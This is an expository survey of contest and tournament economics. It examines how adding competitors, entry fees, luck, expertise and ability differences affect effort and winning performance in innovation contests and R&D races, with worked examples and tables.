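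For the same reason, Terwiesch and Xu find that a sponsor who wants only the best solution should charge no entry fee for either kind of project. If solvers face fixed costs of taking part, subsidising those costs may even help. A fee can work better if contestants pay it later. In *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), contestants develop a risky project over time and pay only to submit the result. A positive fee then raises the best contestant's expected performance. The findings probably differ because a submission fee doesn't stop anyone from starting but does make a mediocre result less worth submitting, which changes the risks contestants take beforehand.

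### The dispute over expertise

The most contested part of the 2008 paper concerns expertise-based projects, such as adapting an existing manufacturing process to a new site. These involve no luck after the work begins, but solvers differ in expertise and know only their own. A larger field still acts like more draws, because it is more likely to include an expert. Terwiesch and Xu concluded that every solver works less hard when more take part. They found that free entry is optimal for a sponsor who wants only the best solution if expertise has a Gumbel distribution with a scale of at least θ/2, where θ is the return on effort.

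Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018), in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, showed that the effort formula behind these conclusions is not an equilibrium. It doesn't solve the equation for a solver's best choice, and it relies on a starting condition that doesn't always hold. Without fixed costs, the formula makes every solver spend exactly the prize multiplied by their chance of winning, so nobody expects a profit. But an expert could match a weaker solver's performance with less effort, win just as often, and expect a profit.

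Adding solvers changes the corrected effort in two opposing ways. It lowers each solver's chance of winning, which reduces effort, but it also raises the expected quality of the runner-up whom the winner has to beat, which increases effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho prove that the second effect is larger for solvers with high enough ability, so these solvers work harder when the field grows.

Suppose each solver's productivity a multiplies effort and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the prize and the cost per unit of effort are both 1. The corrected formula gives an effort of ((n−1)/n)·a^(n−1). When a third solver joins two, a solver with productivity 0.9 raises effort from 0.45 to 0.54, while one with productivity 0.5 cuts it from 0.25 to 0.17. The winner's productivity at the u quantile is u^(1/n), so productivity multiplied by effort is

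u·(n−1)/n.

Winning performance rises with the number of solvers at every quantile. Unknown abilities therefore reverse the result for equal rivals without luck, even though nothing random happens after the solvers start work.

This reversal isn't general either. If expertise has a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 0.3θ and effort has logarithmic returns, the corrected formula gives a slightly higher mean winning performance with three solvers than with two, but the bottom 38% of the winner's quantiles are lower. Körpeoğlu and Cho use this scale to illustrate that free entry can be optimal below the earlier threshold of 0.5θ. Their conclusion is about the expected payoff, and a sponsor who needs only a modest solution could still prefer two solvers.

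The correction also changes the advice for sponsors who care about the average solution. The 2008 paper had ruled out free entry for them in all three kinds of project. Körpeoğlu and Cho find that free entry can be optimal for expertise-based projects, because the extra effort of the most able solvers may raise the average. Their correction does not affect the results for ideation and trial-and-error projects.

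### When free entry is best

Results that rely on Gumbel luck and logarithmic returns may not carry over to other contests. *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests* (Körpeoğlu, 2015) includes joint work with Ales and Cho that allows any distribution of luck and any increasing, concave return on effort. The sponsor may also use several solutions, not only the best. For any distribution, free entry maximises the sponsor's expected payoff if luck varies enough.

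The reason is that adding a contestant lowers effort but also provides another random draw. With logarithmic returns to effort, scaling up the random shocks increases the gain from the extra draw proportionally and doesn't change the performance lost through lower effort. With other returns, the loss may also change, but the gain exceeds it once the shocks are scaled up enough. In the theorem, the sponsor can adjust the prize as the number of contestants grows. The best prize doesn't depend on that number under logarithmic returns, but it can rise or fall under others.

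Free entry is also more attractive to a sponsor who can use more solutions, since an extra entry may improve several of those the sponsor keeps. In the thesis's main example, it is more attractive when the cost of effort rises steeply, because contestants then reduce their effort less when a rival joins. If the density of luck increases with its value, contestants work harder when more rivals enter, so the sponsor gains from both the extra effort and the additional draw.

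Körpeoğlu compares these predictions with actual contests. In 2000, the mining company Goldcorp published the geological data for one of its mines and offered $575,000 in prizes for proposals on where to drill. More than 1,400 people from 51 countries took part, and their proposals identified or confirmed 110 targets, over 80% of which yielded significant gold. The company could use many proposals and couldn't know beforehand which would succeed, so under the theory, an open contest is better. The organisers of the 2014 World Cup needed a single emblem design and invited only 25 Brazilian agencies to compete. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because nobody observed what Goldcorp would have received from 25 invited geologists or what an open emblem contest would have produced.

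In the published version, *Innovation Tournaments with Multiple Contributors* (Ales, Cho and Körpeoğlu, 2021), the choice between open and restricted entry depends on three features of a contest: the variance of luck relative to the impact of effort, the number of solutions the sponsor can use, and the skewness of luck. Skewness matters because two distributions with the same variance can give very different chances of an exceptional result and can move effort in opposite directions.

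A sponsor would need to estimate these features before the contest, and the upper tail is the hardest to estimate because it depends on rare results. The theorem on spread is also about expected payoffs, so it doesn't imply an improvement at every quantile. For example, if luck is normal and effort falls, greater spread moves the point where the cdfs cross further into the upper tail, but the highest quantiles still fall. For a sponsor choosing between a small invited field and an open call, that exception matters far less than whether luck produces real value or only noise in the judging. If luck is only noise, the extra draws are worth nothing, and additional competitors affect the sponsor only by changing effort.

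## Research tournaments and R&D races

In many research contests, more effort means more attempts. A drug company that doubles its screening budget can test twice as many compounds, although the compounds themselves are no better. Whether an additional competitor improves the winning performance in these contests depends on the total number of attempts by all contestants.

If the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from a distribution with cdf G, and the contestants make K attempts in total, the winning performance has cdf G(x)^K. A larger K lowers this cdf wherever G(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Entry therefore raises every quantile of the winning performance if it increases the total number of attempts, and lowers every quantile if it reduces the total. The cdfs before and after entry can't cross, whereas they often do when performance is effort plus luck.

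### Attempts that contestants buy in advance

*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) models a research tournament in which each firm pays a fixed cost to take part and chooses how many attempts to make at a constant cost per attempt. As in Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error projects, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all attempts, which makes this a Tullock contest with r = 1. If m firms each pay c per attempt and the prize is P, each firm makes P(m−1)/(m²c) attempts, and the total, P(m−1)/(mc), rises with m.

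The total number of attempts rises even if the newcomer is less efficient than the incumbents. When m firms compete for a prize P and their costs per attempt add up to S, they make P(m−1)/S attempts in total. A newcomer's first attempt raises its chance of winning by about one over that total, which is worth S/(m−1). Ignoring the fixed cost, a newcomer with cost c therefore does research only if c is below S/(m−1). Its entry changes the total to Pm/(S+c), which exceeds P(m−1)/S under the same condition. Any newcomer that finds research worthwhile therefore raises the total and improves the winning innovation at every quantile.

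Suppose two firms with costs of 1 and 1.1 per attempt compete for a prize of 210. They make 52 and 48 attempts, or 100 in total. If a third firm with a cost of 1.2 joins, the first two cut back to 50 and 42, but the third firm makes 35, so the total rises to 127.

### Why a sponsor might still admit only two

Fullerton and McAfee nonetheless conclude that a sponsor should often admit just two firms. They fix the total number of attempts rather than the prize. This also fixes the distribution of the winning innovation's quality, and they look for the cheapest way to obtain it. The sponsor chooses the prize and charges every entrant the same fee, equal to the expected profit of the least efficient firm admitted. A single firm isn't enough, because without a rival it can win with a token effort.

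The table shows the sponsor's cost of obtaining 100 attempts from the two or three firms in the example, if taking part has no fixed cost.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 210.0 | 165.0 |
| Entry fee per firm | 47.6 | 12.3 |
| Total fees | 95.2 | 36.8 |
| Sponsor's net cost | 114.8 | 128.2 |
| Cost of the research itself | 104.8 | 108.8 |

Admitting the third firm lets the sponsor offer a smaller prize, but it reduces the fees collected by more, so the sponsor's net cost rises by 13.4. About 4 of this pays for less efficient research, because some attempts move to the firm with the highest costs. The other 9.4 becomes profit for the two more efficient firms, because the common fee has to be low enough for the third firm to enter.

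This result depends on entry fees. Without them, the sponsor pays the full prize and would prefer three firms at 165 to two at 210. If all m firms have the same cost c, the prize needed for K attempts is cKm/(m−1), which falls from 2cK with two firms to 1.5cK with three. With fees, these equal firms pay all their expected profit back to the sponsor, whose net cost is cK plus the firms' fixed costs. The sponsor then prefers two firms only because each additional firm adds a fixed cost.

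The theorem also requires that the ratio of the least efficient admitted firm's cost to the average cost of all admitted firms not fall as more firms are admitted. If the three firms' costs are 1, 2 and 2, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.20 when the third firm joins. Obtaining 100 attempts then costs the sponsor 233 with two firms and 220 with three, so the third is worth admitting unless the fixed cost exceeds about 13. A strong firm facing one weak rival has little reason to try hard, and a second weak rival gives it more reason to do so.

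A sponsor who admits only two firms also has to find the two most efficient ones, and an ordinary auction may not do so. Suppose the two highest bidders are admitted and both pay the third-highest bid. Each firm bids what a place would be worth to it if it were the weaker of the two admitted. A more efficient firm therefore bases its bid on facing an even more efficient rival, so it may not bid more than a less efficient firm. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, every firm bids about 11% of the prize, and the sponsor can't use the bids to tell which firms are more efficient. Fullerton and McAfee propose an auction in which every firm pays its bid, even if it isn't admitted.

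The advice to admit two firms is therefore about procurement costs, and doesn't imply that a third firm would make the winning innovation worse. A charity that offers a fixed prize and can't charge fees would get a better innovation by admitting the third firm.

### Stopping after a good result

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, studies research tournaments in which firms work one step at a time and can stop when they have found something good. The sponsor can't observe how hard firms work, and a court can't verify how good their results are, so an ordinary research contract would be hard to enforce. The sponsor can still promise a fixed prize for the best innovation.

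Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, summarise Taylor's model. In each of T periods, a firm may pay C for one random innovation, and at the end it submits its best. Taylor proved that every firm's best strategy is to continue until it has an innovation that meets some standard z. He concluded that each firm's effort falls as the number of contestants grows, and that free entry is therefore not optimal. The best tournament balances the risks of overshooting the efficient quality and falling short of it.

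The equilibrium standard follows from the decision of a firm that holds an innovation worth exactly z. Let q be the probability that one attempt falls short of z, and let A = q^T be the probability that a rival never reaches z. If the firm stops, it wins only if all n − 1 rivals fail to reach z, which has probability A^(n−1). Another attempt improves on z with probability 1 − q, and the firm's chance of winning then averages (1 + A + … + A^(n−1))/n. At the equilibrium standard, the expected gain just covers the cost:

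(1 − q)·[(1 + A + … + A^(n−1))/n − A^(n−1)] = C/P.

With no deadline, every firm eventually reaches the standard, so A is zero and 1 − q = nC/P. Each firm makes P/(nC) attempts on average, so the total is P/C regardless of the number of firms. The table gives the results when the prize equals the cost of 20 attempts and quality is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Contestants | Attempts by each, two periods | Total | Mean winning quality | Attempts by each, no deadline | Total | Mean winning quality |
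|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 0.796 | 10.00 | 20 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 5.43 | 0.855 | 6.67 | 20 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 7.32 | 0.887 | 5.00 | 20 | 0.960 |

Without a deadline, an extra firm lowers the winning quality at every quantile, even though the expected total number of attempts stays at 20. Two firms each continue until they reach 0.90, three until 0.85 and four until 0.80. With 20 firms, each would make one attempt and accept the result. The total number of attempts no longer determines the distribution of winning quality by itself, because their timing also matters. A firm with a high standard makes its extra attempts after poor results, when they are most useful.

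With only two periods, individual effort at first rises slightly as contestants join, so Taylor's conclusion about effort doesn't hold for every deadline. A firm whose first innovation scores 0.78 will beat a single rival about 61% of the time, and a second attempt isn't worth its cost. Against two rivals who follow the same stopping rule, its chance is only 37%, and it gains more by trying again. Effort does fall in a large enough field, to about 1.33 attempts per contestant when there are 15. But when the deadline is short, a larger field gives the sponsor many more attempts in total, and going from two contestants to three raises every quantile of the winning quality.

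Fullerton and colleagues tested the model with 103 students at the University of New Mexico. The students paid for random numbers between 0 and 999, and the student with the highest number in each group won a prize. Most students seemed to follow a stopping rule, although their cutoffs varied widely. Average research and winning numbers moved in the predicted direction whenever the experimenters changed the size of the group, the number of periods or the prize.

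Students made slightly fewer attempts than predicted in every version of the experiment except the one that combined a large group with many periods. The researchers argue that, over two periods, the most eager students didn't have time to make up for the least active ones. In longer tournaments they did, and sometimes they spent too much. A sponsor who both lengthens a contest and enlarges the field may therefore attract more research than the theory predicts, at least until the losers learn to hold back.

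### Races for the first success

A race rewards the first success instead of the best result. In the standard models, each firm has a constant success rate h, so a firm that hasn't yet succeeded does so in the next short interval dt with probability h·dt. The chance that it is still waiting at time t is e^(−ht). If n firms independently have the rate h_n, the chance that all of them are still waiting is

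e^(−n·h_n·t).

The first success therefore comes at the rate n·h_n, after an average wait of 1/(n·h_n). Entry shortens every quantile of the wait if it raises n·h_n and lengthens them all if it lowers n·h_n, so a customer who needs an invention within a year will prefer the same number of competitors as one who can wait ten years.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumes that each firm pays for its success rate once, at the start. A company that builds a laboratory can't recover the cost when a rival wins. Suppose the prize is 1, a rate of h costs h²/2, and nobody discounts the future. If the rivals' rates add up to a, a firm's expected payoff is

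h/(a + h) − h²/2.

If a firm's rivals have a combined rate of a, its own best rate h satisfies a/(a + h)² = h. When all n firms choose the same rate, a = (n−1)h, so each firm's rate is h = √(n−1)/n and the total is √(n−1). Adding a third firm to a two-firm race lowers each firm's rate from 0.50 to 0.47 but raises the total from 1 to 1.41.

In Loury's model, a firm responds to faster rivals by investing more if its own success rate exceeds the sum of the rivals' rates and the discount rate, and less if its rate is below that sum. Among equal firms, no firm is faster than all the others combined, so adding competitors reduces each firm's investment. The first success still comes earlier, provided that when one firm invests a little more, the others together cut back by less than that increase.

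Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation under the same main title, let firms pay continuously until somebody succeeds. This fits a race in which the main cost is researchers' salaries. The race lasts 1/(a + h) on average, so with the same prize and a running cost of h²/2 per unit of time, the expected payoff is

(h − h²/2)/(a + h).

Setting its derivative to zero and substituting a = (n−1)h gives

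h = 2(n−1)/(2n−1).

Each firm's rate now rises from 2/3 with two firms to 4/5 with three and 6/7 with four.

Adding a competitor makes each firm work faster because it lowers the payoff the firm expects from continuing the race, which the firm gives up when it succeeds. If v is that payoff and the prize is worth 1, succeeding immediately gains the firm 1 − v. The firm chooses the rate h at which its marginal cost, also h, equals that gain, so h = 1 − v. Going from two firms to three lowers v from 1/3 to 1/5, which raises each firm's rate from 2/3 to 4/5.

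| Contestants | Rate of each, cost paid once | Average wait | Spending by each | Rate of each, cost until success | Average wait | Expected spending by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.111 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.094 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.047 |

Both models predict that a firm's expected total spending falls when a rival joins the race. In the second model, the firm spends more per month, but the race ends so much sooner that the expected total still falls. A researcher who compares annual R&D budgets would therefore find that competition increases effort, but could find the opposite in the same industry by comparing the total cost of each finished project.

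Lee and Wilde show that another of Loury's conclusions, about firm size, depends on when firms pay. It applies when the first units of investment have increasing returns, for example because a laboratory needs a minimum set of equipment, and firms enter until expected profits reach zero. If firms pay once, each ends up smaller than the size that gives the highest success rate per dollar, so fewer, larger laboratories could achieve the same speed more cheaply. If firms pay a fixed cost and then keep paying until someone succeeds, each ends up larger than that size. In both cases, a given number of firms invests more than is socially optimal, and free entry brings in too many firms.

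### When a race is also a tournament

Loury's race and Fullerton and McAfee's tournament have the same mathematical form. Performance in the race can be measured as e^(−t), where t is the time of the breakthrough, so an earlier breakthrough is a higher performance. A firm with success rate h performs at x or below with probability x^h. This is also the probability that the best of h attempts is at or below x when the quality of each attempt is uniform between 0 and 1. Faster research in the race therefore has the same effect as more attempts in the tournament. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' combined success rate in the race, or of all attempts in the tournament.

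*The Strategic Equivalence of Rent-Seeking, Innovation, and Patent-Race Games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) gives conditions under which tournaments and races of this kind are strategically equivalent to Tullock contests. Contestants then face the same payoffs for the same choices, so a result about effort in one contest applies to the others. In the example where firms pay once, spending s gives a rate of √(2s), so a firm's chance of winning is its √s divided by the sum of √s across all firms. This is a Tullock contest with r = 1/2, and the standard formula r(n−1)/n² gives the spending in the table.

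With discounting, the equivalent Tullock contest must have a prize that grows with total effort, so results for a fixed prize need not apply. If the prize loses value at the rate r_d, a firm that pays once expects to win h/(a + h + r_d). This is its chance of winning, h/(a + h), times the prize's expected discounted value, (a + h)/(a + h + r_d), which is higher when the contestants together work faster.

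The equivalence doesn't extend to races in which firms pay until someone succeeds. A firm's expected cost in such a race depends on its rivals' speed as well as its own, because a faster rival ends the spending sooner. In an ordinary Tullock contest, a contestant's cost depends only on its own effort. The equivalence also doesn't cover the firms in Taylor's model, which decide whether to continue after seeing their earlier results. Even when two contests give contestants the same payoffs, their value to the sponsor may differ, because the sponsor may use the first invention in one and the best invention in the other.

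### When the number of firms doesn't matter

In all the races above, each firm has one project and controls its speed. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, instead let a firm run several projects. They give conditions under which total R&D doesn't depend on the number of firms or their relative sizes. Under these conditions, firms also choose the socially best projects for the total amount they spend.

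A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a project costs 0.05 and succeeds half the time. A firm earns 1 if it is the only one to succeed, but price competition leaves every firm with nothing if two or more succeed. An additional project then pays off only if every other project fails, because a rival's success would eliminate the profit and an earlier success by the firm itself would already have secured it.

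With K other projects in progress, one more is therefore worth 0.5·0.5^K to any firm, regardless of who owns the others. The fourth project is worth 0.0625 and the fifth only 0.031, so firms run four in total, and a fifth firm would have no reason to start another. The four may belong to one firm, to two firms with two each, or to four firms with one each, and in every case the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%.

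The result changes if, when several projects succeed, a lottery still gives the whole prize to one of them. A single firm again runs four projects, because it has no rival to take the prize from. But two firms run five each, and three firms run 13 in total, because an extra project can now win a prize that a rival would otherwise have received.

Which rule is more realistic depends on what happens to the runner-up. A strong patent resembles the lottery because one of several inventors gets everything. But two companies that independently develop similar unpatented software may compete away most of their profits. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'*, disputes Sah and Stiglitz's claim that their result holds in a wide range of situations. Their result is still a useful warning that splitting an industry into more firms may not add any research projects.

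### Faster with entry, or faster than a planner would choose?

Whether an additional firm speeds up discovery is a separate question from whether competing firms discover things too quickly, meaning faster than a planner who counts everyone's research costs would choose. A firm that succeeds a day before its rival wins the entire prize, but society gets the invention only a day earlier, so each firm can have too strong an incentive to hurry.

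Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in R&D raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, while competition in the existing product market reduces it relative to monopoly. Research in a market equilibrium may be too fast and take too little risk. A monopolist may also find it worthwhile to invent first to keep potential competitors out.

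The November 2026 version of Whitmeyer's paper contains a more general theorem about speed. Each firm chooses any probability distribution of breakthrough times, including a chance of never succeeding, and the first to succeed wins a prize that loses value at a constant rate. Theorem 5.3 states that, at every time t, a firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by t in a symmetric equilibrium as under the best plan that gives every firm the same distribution. The probability that at least one firm has succeeded by t is therefore also at least as high in equilibrium.

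The theorem's main assumption is, roughly, that the marginal cost of raising the probability of success by a given deadline is no lower for a firm that is already more likely to meet that deadline. Many cost functions satisfy this assumption, such as the sum over all deadlines of a convex cost of the probability of meeting each one.

The proof compares how much the planner and a competing firm benefit from a slightly higher chance of success by a deadline t. The planner benefits from a firm succeeding by t rather than just after it only if no other firm has succeeded, and the benefit is the value that the delay would have destroyed. A competing firm gains at least as much in the same circumstances, and it also gains when it overtakes a rival. Suppose the planner's firms were more likely than the competing firms to have succeeded by some deadlines. At those deadlines, a competing firm would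 be less likely to face a successful rival, so it would benefit more than the planner from speeding up. Its marginal cost would be no higher overall, so it would want to speed up, and the original choice couldn't be an equilibrium.

Whitmeyer compares the equilibrium with the planner's solution for the same number of firms, so the theorem doesn't determine the effect of entry. Two examples show that this effect can go in either direction. In both, the prize is worth 1 at time zero and loses value at a rate of 1. The first is Loury's race, where a hazard rate of h costs h²/2. In the second, a firm can guarantee a breakthrough at any date t for 2e^(−2t), or randomise over dates and pay the average of their costs, weighted by probability.

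| Average wait for the first breakthrough | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Constant success rates, equilibrium | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| Constant success rates, planner | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Firms choose dates, equilibrium | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| Firms choose dates, planner | 1.89 | 2.05 |

When firms choose dates, the race is an all-pay contest. In equilibrium, the discounted prize multiplied by the chance that all rivals are later must equal the cost of the date:

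e^(−t)·(1 − F(t))^(n−1) = 2e^(−2t).

No firm succeeds before t = ln 2, or about 0.69, because succeeding that early would cost more than the prize. After that, the probability that no firm has succeeded by time t is (2e^(−t))^(n/(n−1)), where n is the number of firms. The exponent falls from 2 with two firms to 1.5 with three, so an additional firm delays the first breakthrough at every quantile. The planner's formula has 4e^(−t) in place of 2e^(−t), which makes every quantile 0.69 later, so competing firms succeed earlier than this planner would choose.

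The choice of planner matters in the second example. Whitmeyer's planner must give all the firms the same distribution, which leads to duplicated research and uncertain timing. A planner who could assign the work to one firm would choose a guaranteed breakthrough at t = ln 4, or about 1.39. With two competing firms, the first breakthrough comes before that date three times in four and later otherwise, so it isn't earlier than this planner's at every quantile.

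Both comparisons also assume that the prize equals the invention's value to society. If an invention is worth more to the public than to its owner, competing firms may still be too slow. In the example with constant success rates, two firms in equilibrium match the planner's speed if society values the invention at 1.42 times the prize, and three firms match it at 1.77 times. If the social value is between those two levels, two firms would be too slow and three would be too fast.

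## Rivals of different ability

When contestants differ in ability, adding a competitor discourages most of them but can make the strongest work harder. The winning performance may therefore rise, even in a contest without luck. Whether it does depends on how widely abilities differ and what contestants know about each other.

### Ability that only the contestant knows

Suppose winning adds 1 to a contestant's payoff and effort e subtracts e/v, so a higher v means greater ability. Multiplying the payoff by v doesn't change the contestant's choices, but winning now adds v and effort e subtracts e. A programmer who needs half the usual hours for a given result therefore behaves like one who works at the usual speed but values the prize twice as much.

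*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) assumes that contestants know their own ability but only the distribution of their rivals' abilities. Each of the n contestants has an ability v, which is drawn independently from a distribution with cdf H. Contestants don't have to randomise their effort, because rivals who don't know a contestant's ability can't predict that contestant's effort.

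Let β_n(v) be the effort of a contestant with value v, and suppose it rises with v. A contestant who exerts the effort β_n(t) beats every rival whose value is below t, so the expected payoff is

v·H(t)^(n−1) − β_n(t).

Raising t slightly increases the expected winnings by v·dH(t)^(n−1) and the cost by dβ_n(t). In equilibrium these must balance at t = v, and a contestant with a value of zero exerts no effort. Adding up the increments from zero gives

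β_n(v) = ∫ t dH(t)^(n−1), with the integral running from 0 to v.

No effort is better than the one at t = v, because extra effort gains more than it costs when t is below v and less than it costs when t is above v.

In Moldovanu and Sela's version, c is a contestant's cost per unit of effort, so v is 1/c. Their c never exceeds 1, so the lowest possible v is 1 instead of zero. *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Yoon, 2014) uses the all-pay auction to derive most of Moldovanu and Sela's results more simply, for both total effort and the highest effort.

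β_n(v) is also the contestant's chance of winning multiplied by the expected value of the strongest rival, given that this rival is weaker than the contestant. Another competitor lowers the chance of winning but raises this expected value. Körpeoğlu and Cho identified these two opposing effects in contests between solvers with different expertise.

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

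β_n(v) = ((n−1)/n)·v^n.

A contestant with a value of 0.9 exerts effort of 0.405 against one rival, 0.486 against two, 0.492 against three and 0.472 against four. A contestant with a value of 0.5 exerts less effort with each added rival, falling from 0.125 against one to 0.083 against two and 0.047 against three. Adding one contestant to a contest of n raises effort only for those with values above 1 − 1/n², which is 0.75 when going from two contestants to three and 0.94 when going from four to five.

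Strong contestants can respond this way because they have a surplus to lose. Against one rival, the contestant with a value of 0.9 wins 90% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.405, net of effort. A second rival cuts the chance of winning to 81% and the expected payoff to 0.243, even though the contestant works harder.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) prove in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* that this pattern holds for any smooth distribution of ability when costs are linear: the weakest contestants hardly respond to a new rival, those in the middle work less, and the strongest work harder. Their data on programming contests show the same pattern. With a single prize, adding a rival to n contestants reduces effort most for someone abler than a share (n−1)/n of the population. That is someone of median ability when a third contestant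 joins two, and someone at the 89th percentile when a tenth joins nine, so in a large field a new rival most discourages people who are good but unlikely to be the best.

The strongest contestant always wins. With uniform values, the winning performance among n contestants is uniformly distributed between 0 and (n−1)/n, as in the earlier example of solvers with different productivity. Another competitor therefore raises it at every quantile, and its mean rises from 0.25 with two contestants to 0.33 with three and 0.375 with four. When a third contestant joins, each of the original two reduces their effort if their value is below 0.75, so both reduce it in 56% of contests. The distribution of winning performance still improves because the newcomer may be stronger than either of them.

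### Why similar rivals make entry harmful

Entry lowers the winning performance when rivals are equal and raises it when their values are uniform. A single family of distributions connects these cases. Let v = s^a, where s is uniform between 0 and 1 and gives a contestant's rank, as the share of the population that is less able. At a = 0 everyone has a value of 1, and at a = 1 values are uniform. Larger values of a make high ability rarer. Equilibrium effort is

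((n−1)/(n−1+a))·s^(n−1+a).

The winner's rank at the u quantile is u^(1/n), so the winning performance at that quantile is

Q_n(u) = ((n−1)/(n−1+a))·u^((n−1+a)/n).

The factor before u rises with n whenever a is positive, which raises performance, most of all at the top. The exponent equals 1 − (1−a)/n. If a is above 1, the exponent falls as contestants join, which also raises performance. If a is below 1, the exponent rises, which lowers performance, especially at the bottom. Entry therefore raises every quantile if a is at least 1. If a is between 0 and 1, lower quantiles fall and higher ones rise, so the cdfs cross. At a = 0, every quantile below the top falls, as in the contest between equal rivals who randomise.

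| a | Middle half of values | Winner's quantiles that fall when a third joins | Mean winner, 2 contestants | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All equal to 1 | 100% | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 52% | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.510 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 11% | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | None | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.06 to 0.56 | None | 0.133 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.390 |

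At a = 0.2, the mean winning performance peaks at three contestants and then falls towards 0.5. A third contestant raises the mean only if a is above about 0.19. In very large fields, another contestant lowers the mean whenever a is below 1/3.

Similarity matters because the winning performance is the winner's chance of beating all rivals multiplied by the expected value of the best rival below the winner. For a winner at the u quantile, that chance is u^((n−1)/n), which falls as the field grows. It is also the winning performance among equal rivals with a value of 1. At the median, a third contestant reduces the chance by 11%, from 0.707 to 0.630, whatever the distribution of ability. With uniform values, a third contestant raises the expected value of the best rival by 50%, because the better of two rivals is usually much stronger than a single rival. At a = 0.2, the expected value rises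 by just under 12%, which isn't quite enough to offset the fall in the chance of winning. Among equal rivals, the expected value can't rise, since the best of many rivals is no abler than any one of them.

Entry lowers the lowest quantiles of winning performance whenever the least able possible contestant has a positive value. Very poor winning performances occur only when all the contestants are close to the minimum ability, and contestants who are nearly equal respond to entry almost as equal rivals do. If abilities also have an upper limit, the top quantile rises, because the ablest possible contestant is sure to win and exerts effort equal to the expected value of the best rival, which entry raises. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, v runs from 1 to a finite maximum, so the cdfs of winning performance before and after entry always cross.

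When contestants' abilities differ by at most a factor of two, adding a competitor may barely raise the average winning performance. Suppose each contestant's cost per unit of effort is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, as in one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples. When a third contestant joins two, only the most able 9% of people work harder. The mean winning performance rises from 0.841 to 0.850, but the lowest 51% of the quantiles of winning performance fall.

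Moldovanu and Sela mainly studied a question that the statistician Francis Galton posed in 1902, which was how the organiser of a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize. They show that giving everything to the winner maximises expected total effort if the costs of effort are linear or concave. A larger first prize motivates all contestants, especially the most able. A second prize encourages contestants of low and middling ability but makes the most able less eager to come first. If costs are convex, the effort gained from the weaker contestants can exceed the effort lost from the most able. With three contestants, the same range of abilities and costs proportional to the square of effort, the best division gives about 63% to the winner and 37% to the runner-up.

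### Admitting only the ablest applicants

Many sponsors select contestants before the contest starts. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, interviews only about the top 7% of its applicants, according to Sun and colleagues. Unlike limiting numbers at random, selecting by ability keeps the strongest applicant in the contest.

Sun and colleagues found that contestants work hardest when the sponsor admits everyone, whereas *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* found that a contest between the best two produces the highest effort, even though both study the same game. In that game, n applicants have independent private abilities. The sponsor can rank them, perhaps from their records, and admits the m ablest. Contestants learn that they are among the m ablest but not where they rank.

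The two formulas conflict even with three applicants whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If all three compete, a contestant with a value of 1 exerts effort of 0.667. If only the best two compete, that effort is 0.614 under the formula from Sun and colleagues and 0.773 under the formula from *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*.

The difference comes from what contestants infer about their rivals from their own admission. For example, a contestant with a value of 0.5 is equally likely to be stronger or weaker than each of the other two applicants. Both others are weaker with probability 1/4, one is stronger and one weaker with probability 1/2, and both are stronger with probability 1/4. The sponsor would have turned this contestant away in the last case, so admission rules it out, and the admitted rival is stronger with probability (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3.

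Sun and colleagues' formula gives 0.8 instead. They assume that a contestant's own admission gives no information about the others' abilities. When the admitted rival is stronger, their formula omits the requirement that the rejected applicant be weaker than the contestant, which is met here with probability 1/2. Including it changes 0.8 to 2/3, which matches the direct count and the formula in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*.

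This correction reverses the effect on effort. A contestant wins after selection in exactly the cases where they would have won an open contest, namely when they are the ablest of all the applicants. But admission has already ruled out some of the cases where they would have lost. The equilibrium condition for effort therefore becomes

dβ(v) = v·dH(v)^(n−1)/J(v),

where J(v) is the probability that an applicant with value v gets in. Since J(v) is at most 1, selection raises effort. Sun and colleagues divide by a number that is never below 1, so in their calculation selection can only lower it. Their finding that effort can fall and then rise as the sponsor admits more people comes from the same formula.

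With three applicants and uniform values, admitting only the best two raises the winning performance at every quantile. The same person wins but works harder. The mean winning performance is 0.425 when only the best two of three applicants compete, 0.333 when all three compete, and 0.250 when only two people apply and both compete. The third applicant therefore benefits the sponsor in either case, but the benefit is larger if the sponsor excludes the weakest of the three.

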